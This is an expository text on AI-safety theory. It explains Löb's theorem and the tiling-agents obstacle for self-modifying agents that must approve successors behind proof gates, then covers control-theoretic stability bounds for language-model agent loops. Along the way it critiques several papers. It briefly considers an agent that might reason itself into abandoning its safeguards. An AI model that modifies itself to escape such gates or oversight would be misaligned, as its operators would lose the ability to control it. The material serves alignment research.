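A gate that accepts only changes with a checkable proof can protect the budget code through any number of rewrites. But the gate is also software, and someone will eventually want to replace it, perhaps with one that finds proofs faster. If the agent has to approve the replacement by its own rules, it must first prove that every change the new gate would accept is safe. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit its ability to prove this.

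### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Both theorems concern a formal theory T, which consists of axioms that a program can list and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves the sentence φ. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so arithmetic can express "T proves φ" as a statement about numbers, written □φ. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ means that T is consistent.

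Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that a consistent T with enough arithmetic doesn't prove its own consistency:

T ⊬ ¬□⊥

Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, is about the rule "whatever T proves is true", which amounts to □φ → φ for every sentence φ. T can prove a case of this rule only if it already proves φ itself:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥.

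Löb's proof uses three facts about □: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ; T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ); and T proves □φ → □□φ. It also uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as the program q in the previous section referred to its own code. Let ψ be a sentence for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), so ψ amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Now suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
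2. By the first two facts, T proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), and therefore □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. T also proves □ψ → □□ψ, by the third fact, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Together with the supposition, this gives T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. Then T proves □ψ, by the first fact, and with step 4 it proves φ.

### An agent that cannot approve its equal

Suppose the refund agent makes a payment only if T proves the payment safe. The shop offers to replace the agent with a version that is better at finding proofs but uses the same T and the same rule. The old agent can prove that if the new one makes a payment a, then □Safe(a). To approve the new version, the old agent must conclude Safe(a), so it needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every payment a.

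T proves some payments unsafe, such as a payment of $1,000 from a budget of $80. If T also proved the missing step for that payment, then by Löb's theorem it would prove the payment safe, and T would be inconsistent. So a consistent T can't prove the step, and the old agent can't approve the new one this way. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" agents are agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which repeat like tiles on a floor.

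A stronger theory only postpones the problem. Let T₁ be T with the added axioms "if T proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can't approve another that uses T. With n such layers of axioms, an agent can start a chain of n successors, each using a weaker theory than the one before.

The obstacle arises because the old agent doesn't know what the new one will do. If it knew that the next payment would be $45, it could check 45 against 80 and would need no general trust. But there is little point in building a cleverer successor if one can already predict all its choices. *Vingean reflection*, a page on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its makers didn't know which moves it would choose, but they had good reason to believe its moves would be aimed at winning because they knew how it searched through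 possible games. In tiling theory, an agent may therefore refer to its successor's actions only in general terms, such as "every action the successor takes". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published a technical report on such reasoning by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

The obstacle does not apply to the budget code, because T can prove the code safe without assuming anything about the agent's reasoning. So the old agent can approve a successor of any intelligence as safe for the budget, provided all the successor's payments still go through that code. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when safety depends on the successor's reasoning being correct.

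### Repairs within logic

Fallenstein found one way round the obstacle, called parametric polymorphism. It adds to arithmetic a symbol κ for a whole number that the theory never specifies. For each statement φ(κ), it also adds the axiom

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

where T is now the enlarged theory. The agent takes an action only if T proves it safe for the next κ steps. Suppose a proposed successor follows the same rule. If κ is 0, the old agent has nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor acts only on proofs of safety for κ steps, and the axiom turns each of these into safety for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step in which the old agent builds the successor brings the total back to κ, so the old agent can approve it.

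Trusting a proof always uses up one step, which is why Löb's theorem does not block the argument. The axioms are also true for every value of κ, because they hold trivially for 0, and if all of T's theorems hold for n, the axioms hold for n + 1. Someone outside the system can therefore conclude that the chain of agents is safe for any number of steps, but the agent itself proves only the claim about κ. The method suits only requirements that can be counted off step by step, and the agent must also know a good deal about its surroundings. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports that certain proof-based agents tile in environments about which they can prove some basic properties, and shows that causal graphs with a particular structure are one such environment.

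Another repair changes what the agent has to prove. The forum post *Working through a small tiling result* imagines a program that should always accept chocolate and should approve only successors that will keep accepting it. For the refund agent, call an agent X good if it keeps to the budget and, for every Y,

if X accepts Y as its successor, then □Good(Y)

Suppose the refund agent accepts a successor Y exactly when □Good(Y). To accept a copy of itself, the agent must prove that it is itself good. It already has a proof that it keeps to the budget, and the other condition becomes "if □Good(Y), then □Good(Y)", which is trivially true. The agent never has to infer Good(Y) from □Good(Y). A person who trusts T can make that inference from outside T, once for each successor in the chain.

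The post calls the method brittle and gives the example of a bot that accepts a successor Y when it finds a proof that a proof of Y's goodness exists (□□Good(Y)). If T is sound, this bot is harmless. But to approve it, the refund agent would have to prove □□Good(Y) → □Good(Y) for every Y, and Löb's theorem applies again. The repair lets an agent accept copies of itself and some close relatives, but it doesn't give the agent general trust in its own theory.

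### Probabilities in place of proofs

Perhaps certainty is too much to ask, and an agent should have only a high degree of confidence in its own conclusions. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz looked for a function P that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P itself. They required that for all fractions a and b,

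if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

If a sentence λ is equivalent to "P(λ) is less than 1/2", where P(λ) is the probability the reasoner assigns to λ, then P(λ) must be exactly 1/2. If P(λ) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain that λ is false, which would make P(λ) zero. If P(λ) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that λ is true, which would make P(λ) one. The reasoner can know its own probability to any finite precision, but it can't be certain that the value is exactly 1/2.

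Christiano and colleagues proved that such a P exists. It gives the reasoner almost complete knowledge of its own beliefs, with only this small imprecision. The larger drawback is that P is uncomputable. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that results relying on it would therefore remain somewhat unrealistic.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, obtained something similar with an algorithm a computer can run. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it's false, so a probability of 60% is a price of 60 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process prints theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only limited losses.

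If the reasoner kept pricing theorems of some easily recognised form at 60 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and gain 40 cents every time, with no limit on the total profit. A logical inductor must therefore raise those prices towards $1, often long before the slow process proves the theorems. When no quick method predicts which statements are true, the inductor learns how often they are true. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the nth digit being a 7.

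The self-trust theorem is the counterpart of "whatever I prove is true". If Pₙ is the reasoner's probability on day n and f(n) is some later day, then roughly

Pₙ(φₙ, given that P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ≳ p

for large n. On the supposition that it will later give φₙ a probability above p, the reasoner already gives it at least about p. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, which avoids the trouble with sentences like λ. A logical inductor also comes to believe that T has no contradiction with a proof below a given length, even if the permitted length grows very fast with n. It never becomes certain that T has no contradiction at all, because it keeps probabilities of 0 and 1 for sentences that T refutes or proves.

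Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and doesn't make decisions. Its good properties hold only in the limit or after a long time, with poor bounds on how long. For instance, they count the reasoner as having learned probabilities pₙ for sentences φₙ if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N after which

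|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε

and nothing restricts how late N may be. One can even change the prices on any finite number of days to anything at all, and the result will still be a logical inductor. Since a shop trades for only finitely many days, the criterion alone guarantees nothing about any refund it will ever issue.

### Self-trust in agents that weigh outcomes

Demski and colleagues take up a remark by Stuart Armstrong that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agent doesn't need to prove that its successor is safe. It chooses the action with the highest expected value according to its original probabilities, and they say that the agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self.

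Suppose the agent could rewire itself now so that it will refund $45 when the next cracked kettle comes in. By assumption, rewiring is worth the same as taking some ordinary action now and choosing $45 later, which can't be worth more than taking that action and making the best possible choice later. If the agent expects its later self to choose that well, leaving the choice open is worth at least as much as fixing it now, so the agent has no reason to rewire itself. The agent can reach this conclusion without knowing what it will choose later, as long as it knows it will choose by the same rule.

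The result depends on the strong assumptions that each modification changes only one later choice and that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes the second assumption. If the estimate is off by at most ε, the agent expects no self-modification to be more than ε better than leaving itself unchanged.

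Trust in this sense also doesn't make an agent safe. The theorem holds whatever the agent values, so an agent that wanted to empty the reserve account would have just as little reason to change itself. Such trust would be useful for an agent that already wants to keep its safeguards but might otherwise reason itself into abandoning them.

Combining this decision rule with logical induction would be more realistic, but Martín Soto and Demski produced no tiling theorem when they tried this earlier. Demski's current research stream at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, is about when one logical inductor should trust another. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, one inductor would represent human scientific and philosophical progress and the other would represent progress in AI.

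### Whether the theorems reach language models

Some recent papers apply the classical theorems to today's AI. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, models a generative system as having a "reasoning component" Tₙ that grows with the system's capacity. The paper assumes that each Tₙ is consistent, that a program can list its axioms, and that it includes enough arithmetic for the theorems to apply. Under those assumptions, Tₙ leaves some sentences undecided and can't prove its own general reliability.

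Majumdar then concludes that the whole system fails to solve those sentences, which doesn't follow. The paper treats the sentences that Tₙ decides as one part of what the system solves, so the system may still solve sentences that Tₙ doesn't decide. For example, it could look up the right answer in a textbook that uses a stronger theory.

Buono (2026) argues in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* that no finite system of rules, including a language model, can come up with the theorem that states its own limits. The argument has serious gaps. For example, Buono claims that it is decidable whether a system can derive a given statement, because all derivations can be listed. Listing them can confirm that a statement is derivable, but it can't in general show that a statement is not derivable, just as running a program can't show that it never halts.

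The paper's main step is the claim that a system can't derive the statement that some term it can derive matches none of its rules, because rules act on terms and not on themselves. But if such a term exists, a finite computation can find it, and a theory with enough arithmetic can turn any finite computation into a proof. Peano arithmetic even proves the sentence "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency". Buono mentions that the standard Gödelian argument could replace the disputed one, which would prove ordinary incompleteness under the ordinary assumptions.

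Those assumptions fail for a language model's own reasoning. If □φ means "the model asserts φ when asked", none of the three facts in Löb's proof is guaranteed. A model can assert φ but answer no when asked whether it would assert φ. It can also assert φ and "φ implies ψ" but deny ψ. The proof therefore doesn't get past its second step.

Consistency fails as well, because a model can contradict itself when someone rewords a question, as in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so a theory with all of a model's assertions as axioms would prove every sentence, including any claim that the theory is sound. A model with a cap on its output length can also write only finitely many sentences, so it can't state all of arithmetic's infinitely many theorems.

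So Löb's theorem doesn't stop a language model from approving its own reasoning by writing "everything I conclude is correct". But the model can write that sentence whether or not its conclusions are correct, so the sentence doesn't help the shop.

The theorems apply again if the shop puts a formal gate around the model, so that the model only suggests actions and software carries one out only when a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof in T that the action is safe. The combined agent then acts only on theorems of T, however erratic the model is, and it faces the Löbian obstacle if it has to approve another proof-based gate of equal strength.

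Most agents that rewrite their own code avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem by not requiring proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own codebases and keep developing the versions with the best benchmark scores. The paper reports that these scores poorly predict how much a version will improve through further edits. They also don't guarantee that the next version is safe.

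### Unprovable, unsound and unverifiable

A system that can't prove its own soundness may still be sound. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, yet all its theorems are true of the whole numbers. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory with enough arithmetic that does prove its own consistency is inconsistent. If a formal agent produced such a proof for its own logic, its operators would have a reason to switch it off.

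Consistency doesn't guarantee soundness. If we add to Peano arithmetic the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the new theory is still consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but it proves a falsehood. An agent whose conclusions never contradict each other could also reach false conclusions.

Tests such as those in Self-Refine show that language models reason unsoundly. The incompleteness theorems do not predict how often models err, and a model could make far fewer mistakes without contradicting Gödel's or Löb's theorem.

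The theorems also don't prevent a logically stronger outside system from verifying an agent's reasoning. Standard set theory, for example, proves that all theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. It can't do the same for itself, so anyone who relies on that proof has to trust set theory, and the chain of justification ends in axioms that people accept without proof. A logically stronger system doesn't have to be more intelligent, since a small program can check a proof that only a brilliant mathematician could have found. Most engineering purposes don't require a proof that all of an agent's reasoning is sound. Very weak arithmetic is enough to show that the budget code never overspends.

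Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, builds a self-modifying system in which a small trusted checker admits a change only if it comes with a valid proof. A person, a language model or a search program can propose the change and its proof. The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and every change must preserve the results of existing programs. One accepted change lets a number be used as a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof for it exists.

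The system can also change the rules for admitting changes, but only through another gate one level up with its own rules, so no gate has to certify itself. This design still depends on trusting the proof checker, and Amin lists the theory of such repeated reflection among the open questions.

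## Stability theorems from control theory and their assumptions

A proof checker like Amin's evaluates each change separately, while control theory offers guarantees about where a system ends up after many rounds of correction. Engineers use its theorems to keep aircraft level and chemical plants at the right temperature, and several recent papers apply them to AI agents. Applying the theorems requires knowing facts about the system, such as how fast it recovers from an error, and nobody knows most of these facts for a loop that passes text through a language model.

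### Lyapunov functions and contractions

Suppose a thermostat should hold a room at 20 °C, and each minute the heating removes some fraction of the remaining error. The fraction varies with the wind and the number of people in the room, and the engineer knows only that it lies between 10% and 50%. That is too little to predict the temperature, but it is enough to prove stability. Let V be the square of the error. Each minute leaves at most 90% of the error, so

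V(next minute) ≤ 0.81 · V(now)

and V shrinks towards zero whatever the wind does. V is a Lyapunov function, because it is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. The proof needed an inequality, not an equation for the room, which makes the method attractive to people who have no equation for a language model.

A contraction argument doesn't even require the engineer to know the final state beforehand. A procedure F is a contraction if it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor q below 1:

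d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ q · d(x, y)

where d measures distance. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one point then stays where it is under F, and repeated use of F leads there from any start. (The theorem also requires that the space of possible states has no gaps.) For example, let F(x) = x/2 + 10. Starting at 0 gives 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, starting at 100 gives 60, 40, 30 and so on, and both sequences approach 20.

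A reflexive control loop that leaves approved drafts alone can't be a contraction if its check approves more than one draft. In the kettle example, the budget code approves a refund of $80 and also one of $45. The loop returns both drafts unchanged, so the distance between them doesn't shrink, however it is measured. A loop that is a contraction may still settle on a wrong answer, for example by turning every draft into "refund $0".

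### Disturbances

People open doors in a heated room, so the error never quite reaches zero. A system is input-to-state stable if its error always stays below the sum of two parts, one that fades with time and one that depends only on the largest disturbance. If each round keeps a fraction q of the old error and adds at most D of new error, then after k rounds

error(k) ≤ qᵏ · error(0) + D/(1 − q)

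If a loop halves the error in a refund each round but may add up to $2 of new error, the error eventually falls to about $4 or less. If the loop instead removes only 10% of the error each round, with the same $2 added, that limit rises to about $20.

*AOI* (2025), a paper on a system of cooperating language-model agents, proves a bound of this form, where D is the error that the model adds at each step. It assumes the contraction and the limit on the model's error, and the rest of the proof is a few lines of algebra. Whether the bound applies to real agents therefore depends on whether they satisfy these two assumptions.

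The limit on disturbances matters because disturbances that follow a bell curve have no maximum size. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) shows that under such disturbances the system will generally leave any fixed range eventually. A disturbance large enough to push the system out may be rare in any one round, but it becomes almost certain over enough rounds, just as a wrong refund becomes almost certain over enough refunds.

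Culbertson and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee that holds with a chosen probability for a chosen finite number of rounds. V has to fall only on average, and only up to a constant that reflects the typical size of the disturbances. They rescale V into a nonnegative quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. By Ville's inequality, such a quantity has at most a 10% chance of ever exceeding ten times its expected starting value. They tested the method on a simulated two-legged robot walking over steps of random height, where it gave useful guarantees for rougher ground than a worst-case analysis could cover.

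### Switching and dwell time

An agent can also go wrong by switching between procedures that each work on their own. Suppose it has to bring two errors, a and b, to zero. Procedure A replaces a with 2b and sets b to zero. Procedure B replaces b with 2a and sets a to zero. Using either one twice in a row removes both errors. But if the agent starts with a = 0 and b = 1 and alternates between A and B, starting with A, the remaining error doubles at each step, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent might behave like this if its way of fixing prices upset the quantities and its way of fixing quantities upset the prices.

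The cure is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the agent must stay with one procedure. Suppose each procedure has its own Lyapunov function, which falls at a rate of at least γ while that procedure runs. At a switch the engineer has to change from one function to the other, and the new one may be up to ν times higher for the same state. A period of length τ followed by one switch then multiplies the value by at most

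ν · e^(−γτ)

which is below 1 if τ > ln(ν)/γ. João Hespanha and Stephen Morse showed in 1999 that the period needs to be this long only on average, so an occasional burst of quick switches does no harm. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) states their condition as a limit of N₀ + T/τ switches in any window of length T, where N₀ allows for the bursts.

A program can directly enforce a minimum time between controller switches. The filter in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) makes a system keep each controller for at least τ steps, even when the learning algorithm above it would switch to another. τ must exceed log κ / log(1/ρ), where κ bounds the state's initial overshoot and ρ is the factor by which the state then shrinks at each step. With κ = 2 and ρ = 0.6, the bound is 1.36, so two steps are enough.

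### One margin for the whole agent

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, combine these arguments for an AI agent inside a physical control loop, such as an automated vehicle's. They treat the vehicle and the agent as one coupled system. The system's state includes the vehicle's motion, the agent's memory, its adjustable parameters, the controller in use, the way its components connect, and its current goal. The memory depends on sensor readings, messages and tool results. Tools and reasoning take time, so each decision uses slightly old information.

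Eslami and Yu define agency as the authority to change the control arrangements during operation, so a system that controls itself by a fixed rule is autonomous but has no agency. They distinguish five levels of agency, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What the agent can change while it runs | Added cost to the stability margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | None |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Speed of adaptation × sensitivity to it |
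| 3 | Which controller, tool or strategy it uses | ln(ν)/τ for switches between them |
| 4 | How its components connect | ln(ν)/τ for reconnections |
| 5 | Its goals and its own design | Speed of redesign × sensitivity to it |

Their first theorem covers adaptation and switching. While the parameters stay fixed, V falls at a rate of at least γ. Changes in the parameters can push it up again at a rate of at most Lρ, where ρ limits the speed of adaptation and L expresses how strongly V responds to it. The net rate of decline is γ − Lρ, and the dwell-time argument from above gives

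τ > ln(ν)/(γ − Lρ)

With γ = 0.5 and ν = 2, an agent that doesn't adapt must stay with each controller for more than 0.693/0.5 = 1.39 time units on average. If adaptation subtracts Lρ = 0.2 from γ, this minimum rises to 0.693/0.3 = 2.31. If delay subtracts another 0.1, it rises to 0.693/0.2 = 3.47. If adaptation and delay together subtract 0.5, the theorem gives no stability guarantee, however rarely the agent switches. An engineer who gives the agent a slower tool may therefore also have to limit how often it changes strategy.

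The full theorem puts everything into one budget:

γ > Lρ + L′ρ′ + βδ + ln(ν₁)/τ₁ + ln(ν₂)/τ₂

The terms on the right are the amounts of margin used by adaptation, redesign (L′ρ′), a total delay δ, switching controllers and reconnecting components. In the example, adaptation and delay leave 0.2 of the margin. If the agent also reconnects its components every 10 time units with ν₂ = 2, it uses another 0.07 and must keep each controller for about 5.3 time units. When several agents share a system, one may set the speed of adaptation and another the switching, so no single agent can check the total. Eslami and Yu suggest a shared budget or a supervisor.

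The full theorem is flawed as stated because its conditions can hold only if the parameters and design variables are always zero, which means that the agent never adapts. The theorem requires V to be positive whenever the parameters or design variables are nonzero, even if the vehicle and memory have settled. It also requires the vehicle and memory alone to lower V at rate γ while the parameters stay fixed. But if the parameters are fixed at a nonzero value, V is still positive at the vehicle and memory state where it is smallest, and no movement of the vehicle or memory can lower it further.

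The first theorem avoids this problem because its V measures only the physical state. The full theorem can be repaired in the same way if V measures the vehicle and the memory, including their recent history, as in Eslami and Yu's separate result for delay. Eslami and Yu's steps then show that the vehicle and memory settle, while the parameters only stay within limits that the theorem assumes. The figures of 3.47 and 5.3 rely on this repaired version.

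### Hysteresis and the simulations

A thermostat with a single threshold at 20 °C could turn the heater on and off every few seconds. Most thermostats instead turn it on at, say, 19 °C and off at 21 °C, so the temperature has to move two degrees between switches. This gap is called hysteresis.

Eslami and Yu use it to enforce the dwell time. Suppose the agent gives its two strategies a relative score, which is positive when the first looks better. It changes to the first strategy when the score reaches h and to the second when the score falls to −h, and in between it keeps the one it has. The score must therefore move by at least 2h between switches. If it can't change faster than M per time unit, this takes at least 2h/M, and the designer chooses h so that

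2h/M > ln(ν)/(γ − Lρ)

For the bound of 2.31 and M = 1, h has to be more than about 1.16.

Their simulations use a plant with two state variables, two stable controllers and a delayed feedback term. They calculate γ = 0.609 and ν = 2.2, which gives a minimum dwell time of 1.30 seconds without adaptation or delay. The simulated system became stable at a dwell time of about 1.2 seconds according to the paper's text, or 1.35 according to a caption. Longer delays raised this threshold. In another simulation, switching frequently between two ways of wiring the controller made the system unstable, although each worked alone.

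Eslami and Yu also ran two cases that combined all the destabilizing effects. In the first, the agent adapted slowly, kept each controller for 4 seconds and had a delay of 0.03 seconds. The effects reduced the stability margin by 0.392, to 0.217, and the system settled. In the second, the agent adapted quickly, switched controllers every 0.4 seconds and had a delay of 0.2 seconds. The margin was −4.662 and the system diverged. Two cases so far from the boundary are weak evidence for Eslami and Yu's conclusion that the sign of the margin reliably predicts instability. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for stability, so a system with a negative margin could still be stable.

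The printed matrices also don't support the value of γ. That value is the slowest decay rate of the second controller's matrix alone, without the delayed feedback term, which still acts when the delay is zero. With that term included and no delay, the slowest decay rate is about 0.10. A quadratic V falls at up to twice that rate, so γ can be at most about 0.20, and the costs that Eslami and Yu list for the stable run already exceed this. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why that run settled.

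### What the theorems would need from a text loop

These theorems concern states that can be described with numbers. A refund agent's state is mostly text, so applying them requires a way to measure the distance between texts. Edit distance, a natural candidate, counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another, so it puts "refund $45" as close to "refund $95" as to "refund $46".

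Under edit distance, a revision loop can be a contraction only if it ignores the draft it is given. A contraction has to bring two drafts that differ by one character closer together, and the only smaller distance is zero, so it must give both drafts the same revision. Any draft can be turned into any other by changing one character at a time, so the loop must produce the same revision for every draft.

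Researchers often use embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) used them and found that texts settled under repeated paraphrase but kept moving under repeated negation. But a state in control theory has to include everything that affects the next step, and an embedding leaves out details. Two drafts with nearly equal embeddings can contain different amounts, so the budget code will treat them differently.

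The theorems also need a decay rate. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, measured something that looks like one. They had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each, and recorded how much of the text changed in each round t. With the model's default randomness, the average followed the curve

0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

very closely. Apart from a floor of 0.7% of the text, the changes shrank by about 60% per round. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared versions of ten abstracts from a run at temperature zero and preferred the final one every time.

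This is good evidence that repeated editing settles down, and a developer could use it to decide when to stop running more rounds. It doesn't supply the γ of a stability theorem, because the curve is an average over 50 texts and the theorem needs a bound for every state the loop can reach. The size of the changes also doesn't show how far the text is from being right. For example, the loop that keeps returning an $80 refund has a change of zero, even though that amount is wrong.

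At temperature zero, all 50 abstracts reached a version that the model returned unchanged, but 8% of them changed again in the last round, so an unchanged version was not always final. This could not happen if the model were a fixed function of the text.

Bounded sensitivity is another requirement. A function has a Lipschitz bound K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that standard self-attention, the operation language models use to relate the words of a text to each other, has no such bound over all possible inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that bounds exist over limited regions, but grow with the length of the text and the size of the input numbers. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers the lack of a global bound only a minor limitation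 in practice, because a model has finitely many possible inputs, which are therefore bounded.

A finite bound on a network's sensitivity can be too large to prove stability. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models of 145 million parameters while limiting how much their outputs could change when their inputs changed. With a bound of 10, the model correctly predicted 21.2% of the next tokens in internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. Loosening the constraints enough to match the ordinary model raised the bound to 10^264. The real sensitivity is probably far smaller, since the numbers inside the trained network stayed modest. But a proof can use only the bound, and proving contraction requires a bound below 1.

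Even a tight bound on the network wouldn't prove that a correction loop running through text converges, because the network only scores each possible next token and the software then picks one. If "approve" and "deny" have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the input can reverse the decision. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) avoids this problem by looping inside the network, before it produces any text. Each round multiplies the previous vector by a factor α and passes it through layers with Lipschitz bound λ. If αλ is below 1, the loop is a contraction and its internal state provably converges. Designers can therefore build this condition into a loop over vectors, though the proof doesn't show that the answer is correct.

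Hysteresis has a similar problem because it works only if the score can't change faster than M, and a language model's rating of two strategies can jump from one call to the next. A timer would still enforce a minimum dwell time, but the designer would need γ and ν to choose its length. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* discusses a related formula for a linear process with bounded noise. It notes that "nothing establishes" these conditions for an agent, and uses the formula only for a rough first guess at the setting.

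Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their constants may be hard to verify for language models. Their model also treats a message to the agent as its intended content plus a term Δ for semantic variability, or ambiguity, but they set Δ to zero and leave it for later work. For the refund agent, Δ would be the gap between what the customer or the policy means and what the agent understands. Closing that gap is a large part of judging whether a complaint is justified. Their first theorem is therefore most useful where an agent adjusts a numerical system whose behaviour engineers have already measured.

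### The model's mistakes as a disturbance

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model supervises power grids, vehicles or robots. Du and Chan recommend that the model adjust goals and settings slowly, while an ordinary controller with proven stability makes the fast adjustments. In a heated building, for example, the model might read the weather forecast and the occupants' messages once an hour and choose a target temperature for the thermostat.

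Much of this arrangement fits existing theory. The model's thinking time acts as a delay. A failed call acts like a lost network packet, after which the controller keeps its last setting. The limited set of numbers that the model can output acts like rounding. For its mistakes, Du and Chan write the chosen setting as

θ = θ* + δ

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error, and they assume that large errors are rare:

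P(|δ| > ε) ≤ p(ε)

for some function p. If the controller's sensitivity to its settings has a bound K, an error of δ changes its commands by at most K|δ|. A controller that is input-to-state stable would then keep the building within some distance of the desired temperature, and the distance would depend on the size of the model's errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each system has to supply its own constants and its own proof.

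If each call were shown to have at most a 1% chance of an error above 2 °C, the chance of at least one such error in 24 hourly calls would be at most 24%. After 100 calls, adding up the chances gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. Culbertson and colleagues found the same limitation for disturbances without a maximum. This suggests that such guarantees should state how long they last.

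For most systems, nobody has even a figure like 1% for the error rate. A model can be confident when it is wrong, so its own probabilities don't reveal how often it errs. Du and Chan regard a bound on this error as the field's most important open problem, and they found almost no Lyapunov or input-to-state analyses of loops that contain a language model. Their abstract describes hallucinations as bounded disturbances, but their later discussion contradicts this.

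Conventional software can sometimes supply the missing bound. If it limits the target to between 18 and 22 °C, and the ideal target lies in that range, the error is never more than 4 °C, whatever the model outputs. The budget code limits a refund to between $0 and $80, but when the right refund is $45, the error can still be as large as $45, so the bound is not very useful. Limits of this kind don't help with yes-or-no decisions.

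The survey finds that guarantees weaken as the model controls the machinery more directly. LLM4PLC uses a model to write code for industrial controllers, and engineers can verify the code before it runs. In SayCan, a model plans a robot's tasks, and a learned estimate of what the robot can do rules out infeasible steps. RT-2 outputs the robot's actions directly and has essentially no formal guarantee. Du and Chan think such systems need a safety filter, which is software that corrects or blocks unsafe commands.

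### Corrections that arrive late

More checking should make errors smaller, but control engineers know that strong corrections based on old information can make them larger. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, released in June and revised in September, works out when this would happen among agents that exchange claims while a verifier corrects them. In the simplest case

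e(t+1) = e(t) − b · e(t−δ)

where e is the error, b the strength of the correction and δ the number of rounds by which the verifier's information is out of date.

Suppose a refund estimate has been $10 too high for several rounds, and the verifier subtracts the whole error it measured, so b = 1. If its information is current, the error is gone after one round. If the information is two rounds old, the errors in dollars are 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, 40 and so on. The swings grow because the verifier keeps correcting the error from two rounds earlier instead of the present one. With the same delay and b = 0.3, the estimate overshoots by $2.60 and then settles.

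The error dies out exactly when b is above zero and below

2 · sin(π/(4δ + 2))

This limit is 2 without a delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.618 with two rounds and 0.285 with five. In a network, the agents also pull each other towards agreement. This pull can raise the limit if their messages arrive instantly and the pull is not too strong. If the messages arrive as late as the corrections, the sum of the pull's strength and the correction's strength has to stay below the same limit.

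Even a stable network settles at a distance from the truth if some agents keep pushing a false claim. Stronger correction reduces that distance. The designer therefore wants strong correction, but its strength has to stay below the stability limit, which falls as the delay grows.

If the agent waits for the verdict on its current draft, the loop has no delay in this sense, however long the check takes. In this model, such a loop would become unstable only if each correction were at least twice the error. Instability is a greater danger for teams in which writers keep working while reviewers comment on earlier drafts.

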